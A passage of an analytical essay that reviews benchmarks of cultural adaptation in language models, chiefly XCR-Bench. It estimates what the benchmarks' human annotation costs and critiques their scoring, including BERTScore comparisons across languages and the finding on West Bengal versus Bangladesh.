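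Some of this disagreement is noise, because readers highlighted passages of different lengths and GPT-4o made mistakes when grouping them. Also, only eight of the readers were from India. Even so, the results suggest that a reader's country only weakly predicts what they will understand.

### Putting a misunderstanding right

A visitor to Tehran asks a taxi driver for the fare, and the driver says it is nothing, out of politeness, expecting the visitor to insist on paying. The visitor says thank you and walks off. Knowing the custom would have prevented the mistake, but once the driver calls out, the visitor needs to apologise, pay and remember the custom for the next ride.

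A judge scores a translation or an adapted recipe once, and nobody replies to it, so the model gets no sign that it has offended someone. In the *Friends* test, the model writes both sides of the conversation, so it never has to respond to an unexpected reply. SocialCC has several turns, but in its published examples the two characters are discussing a third person who isn't there. In one, Sasha may find out about King's Day in time to change the plan, but never has to make up with Mary after offending her.

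In newer tests, the other person responds. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) describes 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. The tested model has a goal, such as getting a favour, and talks to a character with a cultural identity. The character lets the model reach its goal only if it avoids blunders and follows the local norms, which are never stated. The two meet repeatedly, so a model with a memory can learn from earlier failures. A model judge also scores the tested model's social reputation.

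In *CultureConverse* (2026), a simulated user from East or Southeast Asia asks an assistant for help and gradually reveals the relevant circumstances. For instance, a user planning a dinner might mention only in the fourth message that a guest is fasting. The judge knows all the circumstances from the start, so it can check whether the assistant asked good questions or rushed ahead on a wrong assumption.

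In both tests, a language model plays the person from the other culture. If that model has a stereotyped idea of Japanese manners, the learner will succeed by picking up the stereotype. *CultureConverse* cites research showing that invented personas can misrepresent a group. Having people from each country play some of the characters would help show how serious the problem is.

### The choice of subject

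Substitution can't capture differences in aboutness, meaning which topics matter to people in a culture. Someone localising an American quiz on personal finance for Bangladesh can change dollars to taka and the retirement account to a provident fund, but the new quiz still won't cover how much to give at a cousin's wedding, because the original didn't.

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly the widely used MMLU test reflects its origins. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compiled from English sources. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages. The team had 200 annotators review a sample of 2,850 questions, with at least three annotators per question.

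*Global MMLU* found that 28 percent of the MMLU questions it examined required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that depended on one culture, 86.5 percent concerned a Western culture, and most of those were about the United States. Of the questions that depended on one region, 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe. Some of the questions tell the model to judge actions by American moral standards, and they still test knowledge of American morality when they are translated into Yoruba.

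The team also ranked 14 models on the culture-dependent questions and on the rest, and compared each ranking with the one for the whole sample. Averaged over the languages, there were 5.7 changes of rank on the culture-dependent questions and 3.4 on the others. Part of that difference arises because the other questions make up 72 percent of the whole sample, so rankings based on them will be closer to the whole-sample ranking. More than half of the culture-dependent questions come from the humanities, compared with a tenth of the others, so some models may have moved up because they are better at history or philosophy.

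The 28 percent figure probably understates how much the choice of subject matters, because the annotators judged whether answering a question requires cultural knowledge, not whether an examiner elsewhere would have asked it.

One alternative is to start from questions that people in each country wrote. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) collected such questions in 13 languages, mostly from existing tests built on local exams and other local sources. They had the questions translated into English and tested roughly 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on both versions to see whether the original language or English gives a model better access to its knowledge about a place.

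Comparing the two scores directly wouldn't answer this, because a model may do better in English merely because its English is better. The researchers therefore also tested the models on culturally neutral questions from Global-MMLU. They used a standard formula from educational testing to put all the results on one scale:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

For each kind of question, they subtracted a model's ability in English from its ability in the local language. They then subtracted the gap on neutral questions from the gap on local ones:

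knowledge gap = local-question gap − neutral-question gap.

In Chinese, the average gap was −0.44 on neutral questions and +0.48 on local ones, so the knowledge gap was 0.92. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, a 0.92 increase in ability would raise that chance to about 72 percent. In Telugu and Nepali, models did worse than in English on both kinds of question, but the average gap was −1.22 on neutral questions and only −0.27 on local ones, so the knowledge gap was still 0.95.

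The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98 percent of model-language pairs. If this is right, an English-language test about Nepal may underestimate a model's knowledge of the country. The same could apply to the *Friends* test and SocialCC, which are also in English.

But the design makes this result more likely. The neutral questions were first written in English, and the local questions in the local language. Translation tends to make a question less clear, so each kind of question favors its original language. Subtracting one gap from the other adds these two advantages. Native speakers rated the English translations and the team kept only the good ones, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Neutral questions originally written in Nepali or Chinese would be a useful check.

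Local exams don't fully solve the problem of which subjects to test either, because they cover what a country's examiners want students to know. That may have little to do with what people talk about at a wedding.

### Culture as something people do

Adding more kinds of questions would fill some of these gaps, but Zhou and colleagues argue that the same limitations keep returning because researchers treat culture as a set of facts attached to a group. They draw instead on sociocultural linguistics, particularly the work of Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall. In this view, people create and change culture as they interact. They use words, accents and clothes to show who they are in relation to someone else, and the same person may do this differently with parents and with colleagues.

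Zhou and colleagues give the example of the word "pop" for a fizzy drink, which can be a sign that a speaker comes from the American Midwest. Someone who knows this might say "pop" to sound down-to-earth, or stop saying it after moving to New York. A database entry stating that Midwesterners say "pop" records the association but not what a speaker is doing with it. Zhou and colleagues also argue that researchers who collect such facts from what people write about cultures are mainly collecting stereotypes.

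The Chanukah joke in *Friends* illustrates the objection. Joey, who isn't Jewish, borrows the festival from Chandler's old roommate to make light of a power cut. Diwali may be a reasonable counterpart to Chanukah in a list of festivals, but the list can't show that Joey is joking with a festival that isn't his own.

Despite this objection, culture-specific items are useful in practice because they are observable. Two people can mark them in a text and compare their answers, which is much harder to do with a shifting relationship. The Goodreads readers agreed little about what was difficult, but they agreed more about cultural passages than about difficult passages in general. Saha and colleagues therefore see culture-specific items as a sensible starting point for a reading assistant that knows nothing else about its user.

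Items can also be taught. A newcomer can learn the date of King's Day in a minute, and a model can get it from a reference work. Good intentions often aren't enough without such knowledge, since Sasha can't protect a holiday she doesn't know exists. Wu and colleagues count knowledge as one of three parts of cultural competence, alongside awareness and behaviour. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (2026) treats cultural awareness, sensitivity and competence as different levels, each with its own observable behaviour. The chrysanthemum example shows that a model can sometimes avoid a blunder without knowing the exact fact, though the model in that case still needed to know something about flowers and death.

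This reply justifies testing items, but it doesn't justify calling the result cultural competence. Zhou and colleagues suggest calling much of this work localisation, a more modest term for making a product suit its users in a particular place. A test of localisation can reasonably check whether a model converts a recipe's measurements or offers a restaurant in Dubai instead of one in Cambridge. A claim that the model understands Dutch culture would need other evidence, such as how it handles the case of a Dutch colleague who would rather work on King's Day.

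## Why are realistic item pairs costly to build?

Kabir and colleagues say earlier tests were narrow because realistic item pairs are costly to build. Someone who knows both cultures could still write a single pair, such as a sentence about Halloween and a version for readers in Dhaka, in a few minutes. Their paper gives no budget, but it describes the making of XCR-Bench in enough detail for a rough estimate of the work.

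### From a database to a sentence

The team started with two collections of facts about cultures. CANDLE contains 1.1 million statements, for example that Americans wear wedding rings on the left hand. The Cultural Atlas describes each country's norms, based on interviews with members of its communities. The team picked out culture-specific items by hand, mostly from facts about the United States and Britain, and added background on each from Wikipedia. The background for Halloween covers decorations, costumes and trick-or-treating.

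GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 then each wrote an everyday sentence containing the item. Two people judged the three sentences for accuracy, fluency and realism and kept the best. For Halloween, they kept the remark about decorating the house at the weekend.

Using models makes this step cheap, but some of the chosen sentences are less realistic than that one. In one, a man arrives ten minutes early for a meeting because punctuality "is important in American culture". In another, a woman never takes off her wedding ring, which is described as a symbol of love and commitment. People rarely explain their own customs like this. The models received the background note with their instructions and probably worked some of it into the sentences.

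Two annotators also gave each item two labels: a category based on Newmark's, and one of the finer elements under Hall's levels. Halloween is a "social tradition" and a "ritual". The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 for the categories and 0.64 for the elements. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often the annotators use each label. If each label was about as common in their annotations as in the finished collection, chance agreement would be 23 percent for the seven categories and 9 percent for the 25 elements. The annotators would have chosen the same category for about 75 percent of the items and the same element for about 67 percent. Someone would have had to settle roughly 250 disagreements about categories and 340 about elements.

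### Four permitted outcomes

Native annotators for each target culture then adapted the sentence, once in English and once in their own language. They and an expert had attended two training meetings of about an hour each. The guidelines allow four outcomes, illustrated here with their Arabic examples.

| Outcome | When it applies | Original | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct equivalent | The target culture has the same thing, or nearly the same | A pub gathering | A *qahwa* (coffee) gathering |
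| Functional equivalent | Something different plays a similar part | Trick-or-treating | Children receiving Eid gifts |
| Neutral term | There is no clear counterpart, but neutral wording fits | Friendly banter | Light-hearted teasing |
| Non-transferable | Any adaptation would conflict with local norms | Meeting through a dating app | None |

These outcomes are hard to distinguish, even in the guidelines' own examples. Apart from the alcohol, friends meet in a pub much as they meet over coffee, so an annotator could just as well call the coffee gathering a functional equivalent.

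Two annotators worked independently on each sentence. If their versions differed, they discussed them and the expert made the final choice. This didn't always produce a single answer. In the English version of the Halloween sentence for Arabic culture, the family decorates for an "Eid or Ramadan celebration", although a real family would know which one it was celebrating.

Kabir and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed on an adaptation. Whenever the expert chose between two good versions, the team had already paid for a second reference answer. Publishing both would have cost little and made the scoring fairer for models whose adaptations keep the long drive.

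### Counting the work

The abstract of XCR-Bench originally gave its size as 4.9 thousand parallel sentences, but the body of the paper gives 4,136, and a later version of the abstract gives 4.1 thousand. The smaller number fits the paper's counts of items by category and element, which add up to 1,034, because 1,034 original sentences adapted for four cultures make 4,136. Including the originals would bring the total to 5,170, which doesn't match 4.9 thousand either.

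The number of adaptations that people had to write is much larger:

1,034 sentences × 4 cultures × 2 annotators × 2 languages = 16,544.

The true number is slightly lower because annotators wrote nothing for non-transferable items.

Kabir and colleagues don't say how long the XCR-Bench sentences took to write, but we can make a rough estimate from Cultivar, the test made by moving old sentences to new places. Chen and colleagues report that Cultivar's annotators spent 4 to 12 hours on 200 sentences, or about 1.2 to 3.6 minutes per sentence. They were checking model-written drafts, each in two languages, and writing from scratch probably takes longer. If an XCR-Bench annotator needed two to five minutes to write both language versions of a sentence, the writing took about 280 to 690 hours.

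The team paid each annotator at least in line with the local minimum wage, which varies. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) paid students in Southeast Asia $18 an hour to label and translate text, a rate it describes as higher than usual. At that rate, the team's writing would cost roughly $5,000 to $12,400, or $1.20 to $3 per finished pair. This estimate excludes training, labelling, choosing the sentences and the expert's time.

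That sum would be a noticeable but affordable expense for a university group, and it is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. Cost better explains why these tests cover so few cultures.

### One set for each pair of cultures

Item pairs made for American and Chinese culture are of little use for American and Nigerian culture. The direction of adaptation also matters. In *Adapting Entities across Languages and Cultures* (2021), Peskov, Hangya and colleagues had people name German counterparts for famous American people and places, and American counterparts for German ones. They note that Berlin is the German counterpart of Washington, DC, but that people agree less on Berlin's American counterpart, because Berlin is also a centre for technology and film.

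With n cultures, there are n × (n − 1) directed pairs. The table uses the same assumptions as before, with 1,034 sentences for each directed pair.

| Cultures | Directed pairs | Estimated cost of the writing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $2,500 to $6,200 |
| 5 | 20 | $25,000 to $62,000 |
| 10 | 90 | $110,000 to $280,000 |
| 60 | 3,540 | $4.4 million to $11 million |

XCR-Bench covers four of the 20 directed pairs among its five cultures, if the United States and Britain count as one. SocialCC, the test with the Dutch holiday, covers 60 countries. It could cover so many because its scenarios use facts about each country and don't need a counterpart for every item in every other country.

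Adapting everything from one source culture, as XCR-Bench does, and then linking the results would take less work, but the links would often be poor. Ten cultures would need only nine sets instead of 90. However, Eid-ul-Fitr and the Lantern Festival both replace Halloween in XCR-Bench, so linking would pair them with each other. Someone adapting a Bangladeshi story about Eid for Chinese readers would more likely choose the Lunar New Year, when families also gather and children also receive money.

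### People who know both cultures

The XCR-Bench team recruited annotators through its academic contacts. The Chinese annotators were doctoral students in Britain, the Bengali annotators were doctoral students in Britain or the United States, and the Arabic annotators were undergraduates in Saudi Arabia. All worked or studied in language technology or a related field.

People who have moved abroad are a sensible choice because they know both cultures, but they may have missed recent changes at home. A doctoral student in Manchester may also use different expressions from a shopkeeper in Chittagong. The Saudi undergraduates were closer to their readers but probably knew less about everyday life in the United States. The facts supplied from CANDLE and the Cultural Atlas were about rituals and traditions, which are only part of everyday life.

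The Bengali versions required even more specific knowledge. The main text describes two native annotators for each target culture, but the appendix describes two for each language. If the appendix is right, the same two people wrote for both West Bengal and Bangladesh, and at least one of them probably wrote for a place where they hadn't grown up.

The expert is also hard to find. According to the main text, this person has cultural and anthropological expertise, but according to the appendix, the experts have doctorates in computational linguistics or a closely related field. Some people may well have both, but a team that requires both will have far fewer candidates.

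Annotators are easier to recruit when one side of the comparison is English-speaking, because researchers all over the world learn English and see American films. A team working on Mongolia and Nigeria would struggle to find even two annotators who knew both countries well.

### A counterpart for each context

Peskov and colleagues asked who the German Bill Gates is and received several reasonable answers. The best choice depends on what the original sentence says about Gates. Carl Benz founded a company that helped create an industry, although it made cars. Konrad Zuse was a computer pioneer. Dietmar Hopp co-founded a large business software company, and Andreas von Bechtolsheim made his career in Silicon Valley.

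A model might replace Halloween well in a sentence about decorations and badly in one about costumes, so a thorough test would use each item in several sentences. XCR-Bench has 1,098 different items in 1,034 sentences, so most items can appear only once, and the test wouldn't show such differences. Writing three sentences for each item would roughly triple the work.

Pairs also go out of date. Peskov and colleagues suggested replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in the American version of the doughnut sentence, because the two held similar political posts. Both have since left office. Singh and colleagues graded sushi and K-pop as only partly familiar in India, but both may become ordinary there within a few years. A model could then reasonably leave sushi unchanged, but the old annotations would still mark it as something that might need adapting.

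Someone therefore has to review the pairs regularly, which makes the expense recurring. Researchers may not plan for this. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 cultural benchmarks in *Hire Your Anthropologist!* and argue that many benchmarks treat culture as a set of static facts.

### What other projects spent

The datasets in this table differ too much for a strict comparison of price, but they show what each kind of human work produced.

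| Dataset | Human work | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCR-Bench | Two annotators and an expert per language | 4,136 adapted sentences, each in two languages | 280 to 690 hours of writing (estimate) |
| CulturalRecipes test set | Six volunteers, then three of the researchers | 66 adapted recipes | 7 hours, plus corrections |
| *Friends* dialogues | Three hired annotators | 3,192 marked items, without counterparts | Not published |
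| CAMT | Mainly a hand-made table of categories | 6,948 sentences with translations | Not published |
| German and American names | Ten volunteers, then five translators | Counterparts for famous people and places | 20 hours, plus 5 to 10 for rating |
| Cultivar | One person per place | 5,400 relocated sentences in 27 versions | 110 to 320 hours |

Cao and colleagues report an average of 6.4 minutes per recipe, so all 66 took the volunteers about seven hours. An English recipe in the larger collection has nine ingredients and seven steps on average, so a volunteer could make a dozen or more cultural decisions per recipe. But nobody recorded which ingredient or step replaced which, so turning the recipes into labelled item pairs would require another round of annotation.

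Singh and colleagues had the *Friends* annotators settle disagreements by discussion because of research suggesting that a few small group discussions can produce better answers than a large crowd of people working alone. But discussion takes up every annotator's time at once. If each of the 1,110 conversations took five minutes, the three annotators would have spent about 280 hours in total. They marked what was foreign to India but didn't write Indian substitutes, so a test of substitution would still need reference answers.

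Yao and colleagues avoided most of this work with their automatic pipeline for CAMT, but as a result more than half of the items have no recorded translation. A recorded translation is usually another name for the same thing. A translator can use the Chinese name for Wiener schnitzel to refer to the dish, but not to work out which Chinese dish could replace it in a story.

### Budgets that researchers do publish

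Claims that cultural data is expensive are much easier to find than figures for its cost. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers usually described how researchers found their annotators and how much material was labelled, but often left out pay, training and agreement between annotators.

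Kunilovskaya and colleagues do estimate the cost of their own labelling. To check the language model, 12 people, including professors and students, labelled the annotation practices in 41 papers by hand, and the team valued their time at about €6,300, or roughly €150 per paper. Most of that amount would not appear in a list of payments to annotators, because the researchers did at least some of the work themselves. The same is true of Cultivar, whose annotators are all named as authors.

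Peskov and colleagues spent little money. Five Americans and five Germans each worked for two hours without pay to suggest counterparts, and the team then paid five translators $40 each, $200 in total, to rate the suggestions. For *ExCAM* (2026), a project on scoring cultural awareness, four people spent four to six hours each annotating 100 texts, at an estimated cost of €340. That is €3.40 per text, but the annotators were judging errors and explanations, which is easier than inventing a counterpart.

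Other projects publish hourly rates, which vary widely by country. Annotators for *CuBEs* (2026), a test of how models behave in different cultural settings, cost $13 an hour in the United States, $7 in Nigeria and $5 in India. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), outside companies charged about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. These charges also cover recruitment, management and quality checks, so they aren't directly comparable with the *CuBEs* rates.

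### Looking up counterparts in a database

Peskov and colleagues also tried to find counterparts automatically. Their simplest method used Wikidata, which lists properties such as occupation or political party for each entry. For each American entry, a program searched for the German entry with the most similar properties, and vice versa.

The team designed the program to compare which properties an entry has, but not their values, because requiring the same party would rule out every American counterpart for Merkel. No American politician belongs to Germany's Christian Democratic Union. But the method also discards most of what makes a person distinctive. One of its possible answers for Merkel was Woodrow Wilson, who also had a political party, a doctoral adviser, a religion and some awards.

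Another method turns each name into numbers based on its use in Wikipedia, much as Cao and colleagues did with words in recipes. To find a German counterpart for Bill Gates, a program calculates

Gates − United States + Germany

and looks for the German name with the closest numbers. The subtraction and addition are meant to remove what is American about Gates and replace it with something German while keeping the rest.

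Across the four sets of names, the first five Wikidata suggestions included 0 to 7.5 percent of the human answers, and the first five from the word-based method included 14 to 25 percent. With 100 suggestions, the ranges rose to 15 to 42 percent and 41 to 70 percent, respectively. These figures understate the number of usable suggestions, because the human answers didn't include every good counterpart. But the translators rated the automatic suggestions below the human ones, so a person would still have to search through a long list.

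Even the human answers scored only between "related" and "similar" on the translators' five-point scale, and agreement among the translators was only fair (kappa of 0.38). The volunteers all chose Bavaria as the German counterpart of California, but they found no clear counterpart for Superman or Homer Simpson, because Germans already know both. Matching by database would still produce a substitute, although keeping the name would be the better adaptation.

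Both methods also work only for things with names. Neither would help with an item such as queueing politely or giving constructive criticism, and XCR-Bench was designed to include many such items.

### Reusing what people have already written

People have already published many recipe adaptations, so nobody had to write any for GlobalFusion. Carichon and colleagues report that its dishes have variations from 19 countries on average. Having many versions of each dish also avoids relying on a single reference, since a model's couscous recipe can be compared with hundreds of others.

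The researchers give up control over how the versions relate to each other. The writer of a Jamaican couscous recipe probably wasn't adapting any particular Moroccan recipe in the collection, and may have wanted to create something new. A difference between the two recipes may therefore reflect Jamaican taste, one cook's preference or the ingredients at hand.

This approach also depends on people having a reason to publish variations. Cooks have one, as do companies that advertise in several countries or dub television series. But few people publish versions of an ordinary remark, such as one about a wedding ring, for readers in four other cultures.

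### Editing a model's draft

Having a model write the first draft is probably the most flexible of the cheaper methods. Chen and colleagues used it for Cultivar because adapting a sentence to a new place takes creativity and variety, which they thought would be hard for people writing from scratch. If every annotator's time fell within the reported range, the 5,400 sentences took 110 to 320 hours. The team didn't time anyone writing without a draft, so the time saved is unknown.

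A draft can also influence the person checking it. In Cultivar, the editing box already contained GPT-5.5's version, and annotators who were satisfied with it only had to tick a box. They may have accepted plausible adaptations that they would never have thought of themselves. This could explain some of the large differences in how many drafts annotators accepted, although GPT-5.5's drafts are probably also better for some places than others.

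The risk is greater for a test in which models choose the counterparts themselves. If GPT-5.5 writes most of the reference answers, GPT-5.5 and similar models will tend to match them. The references may also become less varied, because models tend to pick common options, as they did with recipes. Cultivar largely avoids the first problem because the models only have to translate the finished sentences.

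Researchers could measure how much the model's drafts influence annotators with little extra work. They could have annotators adapt 20 of the 200 sentences before seeing the model's version, then compare those answers with the ones the same annotators accept for the other sentences. They could also insert a few drafts that name a festival from the wrong region and count how many the annotators accept.

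## Does a benchmark built on annotated item pairs measure more?

XCR-Bench covers more than the earlier tests in two ways. Kabir and colleagues designed it to test three skills separately: noticing a culture-specific item, knowing which item suits a Western setting, and finding a counterpart for it in another culture. The *Friends* test combined noticing an item with replacing it. XCR-Bench also has many more items from the less visible parts of culture. But several of the paper's main conclusions depend on how the team calculated the scores.

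### One sentence in three tasks

The Halloween sentence can serve in all three tasks.

| Task | What the model receives | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | "We're decorating the house for Halloween this weekend", with nothing marked | Marks around "Halloween" |
| Prediction | The same sentence with a blank for "Halloween" | "Halloween" |
| Adaptation | The sentence with "Halloween" marked, and a target culture | For Chinese readers, "Lantern Festival", once in an English sentence and once in a Chinese one |

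The instructions for the first two tasks define culture-specific items, give one worked example and say that most of the items will be American or British.

In identification, the exact score is the share of the annotators' items that the model marked with the same wording. Extra marks cost nothing. A model that marks "decorating the house", "Halloween" and "this weekend" scores 100, because Halloween is among them. The lenient score compares spellings, much as CSI-Match does, and pairs each of the annotators' items with at most one of the model's:

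2 × total similarity of the pairs ÷ (annotators' items + model's items).

The model with three marks would score 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 50. A model that marked only "the house for Halloween" would score 0 on the exact measure and 39 on the lenient one.

In prediction, the exact score gives credit only for the original word, so "Christmas" scores 0 even though it fits the blank at least as well as "Halloween". The lenient score uses a language model to compare meanings, so "Christmas" gets partial credit. Adaptation has only a lenient score, BERTScore, which the team calculated for the item and for the whole sentence.

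### Finding an item and filling a blank

Kabir and colleagues tested eight models, including OLMo-2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (a smaller Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs).

| Model | Identification, exact | Identification, lenient | Prediction, exact | Prediction, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 47.3 | 81.7 |
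| Qwen-2.5-Max | 55.0 | 59.8 | 43.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 52.6 | 48.8 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 51.3 | 55.1 | 30.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.9 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7 | 57.2 | 42.9 | 79.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.0 | 60.5 | 46.8 | 81.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 44.9 | 57.7 | 31.9 | 68.3 |

The team concludes that models predict Western items fairly well but struggle to identify them. Their plausible explanation is that filling a blank resembles what language models do in training, whereas identifying items requires judging which words would matter to someone from another culture.

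The lenient scores support this conclusion, but the exact scores contradict it, since every model does worse on prediction than on identification. Neither comparison is fair. Lenient scoring of predictions gives credit for similar meanings, which is more generous than giving credit for similar spellings, and exact scoring of predictions marks good answers such as Christmas as wrong.

Yuan and colleagues have better evidence for this kind of gap, because they checked whether a model that recognised a suitable translation of an item then translated that item well. XCR-Bench could provide similar evidence if it counted how often a model fills the blank with "Halloween" but fails to mark it in the full sentence.

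The table also explains why Llama-3.3 scores lower on the lenient measure of identification than on the exact one. This can happen only if a model marks more items than the annotators did in at least some sentences, so the exact score favours models that mark many items. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes seventh on the exact measure and first on the lenient one, although the paper describes Claude and DeepSeek-R1 as consistently ahead on both.

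Kabir and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode to test whether identification requires reasoning. It scored 52.3 on the exact measure and 59.9 on the lenient one. They call both scores markedly lower than DeepSeek-R1's, but the lenient scores differ by less than 0.1. R1 may simply have marked more items. V3.2 is also a later model than R1, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

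Small differences between the models' scores mean little. All eight exact scores for prediction are whole multiples of 1/524, which suggests that this task used 524 sentences, about half of the 1,034 in the corpus. With that many sentences, chance alone makes each score uncertain by about two points, and DeepSeek-R1's lead over Claude on exact prediction would be three answers.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 may also have had an advantage because they wrote the candidate sentences, and blanks may be easier for a model to fill in its own writing. Claude and R1 led on prediction, but GPT-4o did no better than Qwen-2.5-Max, which wrote none of the sentences. Comparing each model's scores on its own sentences with its scores on the others would show whether writing them helped.

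### Etiquette and the less visible levels

By the paper's counts, 154 of the source sentences have a visible item, 519 have a semi-visible one and 361 have an invisible one. CAMT relies on Wikipedia pages with a country of origin, so it would have excluded most of the sentences with semi-visible or invisible items.

On the lenient measures, models' identification and prediction scores both fell from the visible level to the invisible one. The revised abstract describes the decline as statistically significant for all eight models. However, exact identification scores were lowest at the semi-visible level, and exact prediction scores followed no clear pattern.

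Differences within a level can also be larger than those between levels. On lenient identification, GPT-4o scored 66 for rituals and 38 for "appropriacy" (the paper's label for what is acceptable to do or say), though both are semi-visible. Average scores for the semi-visible level therefore depend heavily on how many sentences of each kind the corpus contains.

All eight models scored lowest at identifying social etiquette, with lenient scores between 38 and 49. Cultural stereotypes were the easiest to identify, at 63 to 84. In one stereotype example, "They're helicopter parents who monitor their child's every move and decision", the item is a fixed phrase that stands out. The annotators marked only "thanked" in the etiquette example "He thanked the stranger who held the elevator door open for him".

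A model that marks "held the elevator door open" has arguably identified the same custom, but it gets no credit under exact scoring and very little under lenient scoring. People in many countries also thank strangers for holding doors, so a model that marks nothing isn't clearly wrong. The low scores for etiquette may partly reflect sentences like this one.

The prediction results support this reading. Five of the eight models scored between 74 and 82 for etiquette on that task, and every model scored lowest on sports traditions, which has only 25 sentences in the corpus. Models that can supply the polite act in a sentence evidently encode some information about the custom, even if they don't mark the same words as the annotators.

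A fairer identification task would have several people mark each sentence and would credit the model for any item that a reasonable share of them chose. It would also include sentences with nothing to mark. The current task signals that there is probably a Western item to find, which makes it easier than noticing one in an ordinary conversation.

### Does adapting in the target language work better?

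For adaptation, the table gives the average BERTScore of the eight models.

| Target culture | Item, in English | Item, in the target language | Sentence, in English | Sentence, in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 35.1 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| Arabic | 30.0 | 66.2 | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| Bengali (West Bengal) | 31.0 | 44.8 | 78.6 | 70.8 |
| Bengali (Bangladesh) | 28.9 | 43.3 | 77.7 | 70.5 |

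Relying mainly on the item scores, Kabir and colleagues conclude that models are better at between-language than within-language adaptation.

The appendix shows that answers in English, Arabic, Chinese and Bengali were each scored with a different encoder, the model that turns words into the numbers BERTScore compares. Two encoders can give different scores to equally good answers, so a score of 30 in English and a score of 66 in Arabic are not on the same scale.

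BERTScore has an adjustment that is meant to make its scores easier to read. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, explain that raw scores usually fall in a narrow range. They therefore pair up random sentences, take the average score as a baseline, and calculate

adjusted score = (raw score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

The baseline depends on the language and the encoder. The adjustment doesn't change how systems rank within one language, and Zhang and colleagues intended it only to make scores easier to read. It doesn't establish that a score of 50 means the same quality in English as in Arabic.

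XCR-Bench switched on the adjustment, which needs a stored baseline for each encoder. According to the documentation for TorchMetrics' *BERT Score*, a software version of the measure, users should supply their own baseline when no ready-made one exists. In another version, string2string, a missing baseline only triggers a warning, and the scores stay unadjusted. If the Arabic scores stayed unadjusted but the English ones didn't, that alone could produce a large gap. For example, with a hypothetical English baseline of 0.4, a raw score of 0.6 in both languages would become 33 in English and remain 60 in Arabic. The paper doesn't give its baselines, so it is unclear whether this happened.

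Other results also suggest that the scale accounts for much of the gap. Each model wrote the English version and then the target-language version in a single reply. It would normally use the same counterpart in both, such as the Lantern Festival, so its choice of counterpart can hardly be twice as good in Chinese. OLMo-2, trained mainly on English, scored 37 points higher in Arabic than in English, a slightly larger gain than the average model's. Item scores were higher in Bengali than in English, but sentence scores were 7 to 8 points lower, so which version is better depends on the measure.

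The team suggests that one cause may be local words spelled in Latin letters, such as *ganbei* (Chinese for "cheers") or *pahela baishakh* (the Bengali New Year). These words could affect the scoring as much as the models, because an English encoder was probably trained on few of them and a model may spell one differently from the annotator.

Other studies give some reason to expect an advantage for the local language. *The Masked Advantage* found that models had better access to local knowledge in the local language. In *x1* (2026), models trained to reason in the language associated with a culture recalled fewer cultural facts than the original models, but more of them were accurate. But on *Macaron*, a test with matched questions in English and 20 local languages and dialects, reasoning models did almost equally well in both. Its questions are multiple choice or true-or-false, so the scores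 are percentages of correct answers and don't depend on an encoder. Choosing an answer is easier than writing an adaptation, but a real difference as large as the one in XCR-Bench would probably still affect the scores to some extent.

The different scales also undermine the finding, based on target-language scores, that models adapt much better for Chinese and Arabic readers than for Bengali ones. In English, where one encoder scored everything, the item scores for the four cultures are only about six points apart, and West Bengal scores slightly higher than Arabic.

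A human score would make these figures easier to interpret. Two annotators adapted each sentence independently, so the team could score one annotator's version against the other's in both languages. If people also scored about 30 in English and 66 in Arabic, the gap would come from the measure. If they scored 60 in both, the models would have a weakness in English.

DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3 are very different models, but their scores differ by less than 0.8 points in all 16 columns of the adaptation results, and by less than 0.25 in the eight columns for Bengali. This may be a coincidence, but some outputs could have been mixed up, so the results need checking.

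The models also had to name the method they used for each adaptation. They often combined two methods, and the most common single method was replacing the item with a cultural equivalent. But the paper's ranking of methods is hard to use because, for Chinese, it lists cultural equivalents as both the best and the worst method for three of the models.

### West Bengal and Bangladesh

XCR-Bench has two sets of Bengali references, so it can also show which Bengali culture a model favours. This is the clearest advantage of pairing one source item with several counterparts.

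Kabir and colleagues found that the models' item scores were slightly higher for West Bengal than for Bangladesh. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o and Claude in English, and for Gemini, Qwen-2.5-Max and Claude in Bengali, ranging from 1.2 to 3.0 points out of 100. When the researchers read the outputs, they saw that models often replaced festivals such as Christmas and Halloween with Puja rather than Eid. For "brother", models used *dada*, which is more common among Hindus and in West Bengal, more often than *bhai*. The researchers point out that about 59 percent of Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh and about 71 percent are Muslim, so the models don't favour the larger group.

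All eight models had higher overall average item scores for West Bengal in both languages. This is better evidence than the fact that every significant difference favours West Bengal, which the paper presents as telling. The team used a one-sided test, which can only find significant differences in that direction.

Even this pattern could partly come from the references. If the annotators kept more of the original wording in the West Bengal versions, any model that kept it would score higher against those versions. Comparing the unadapted English sentences with both sets of references would test this.

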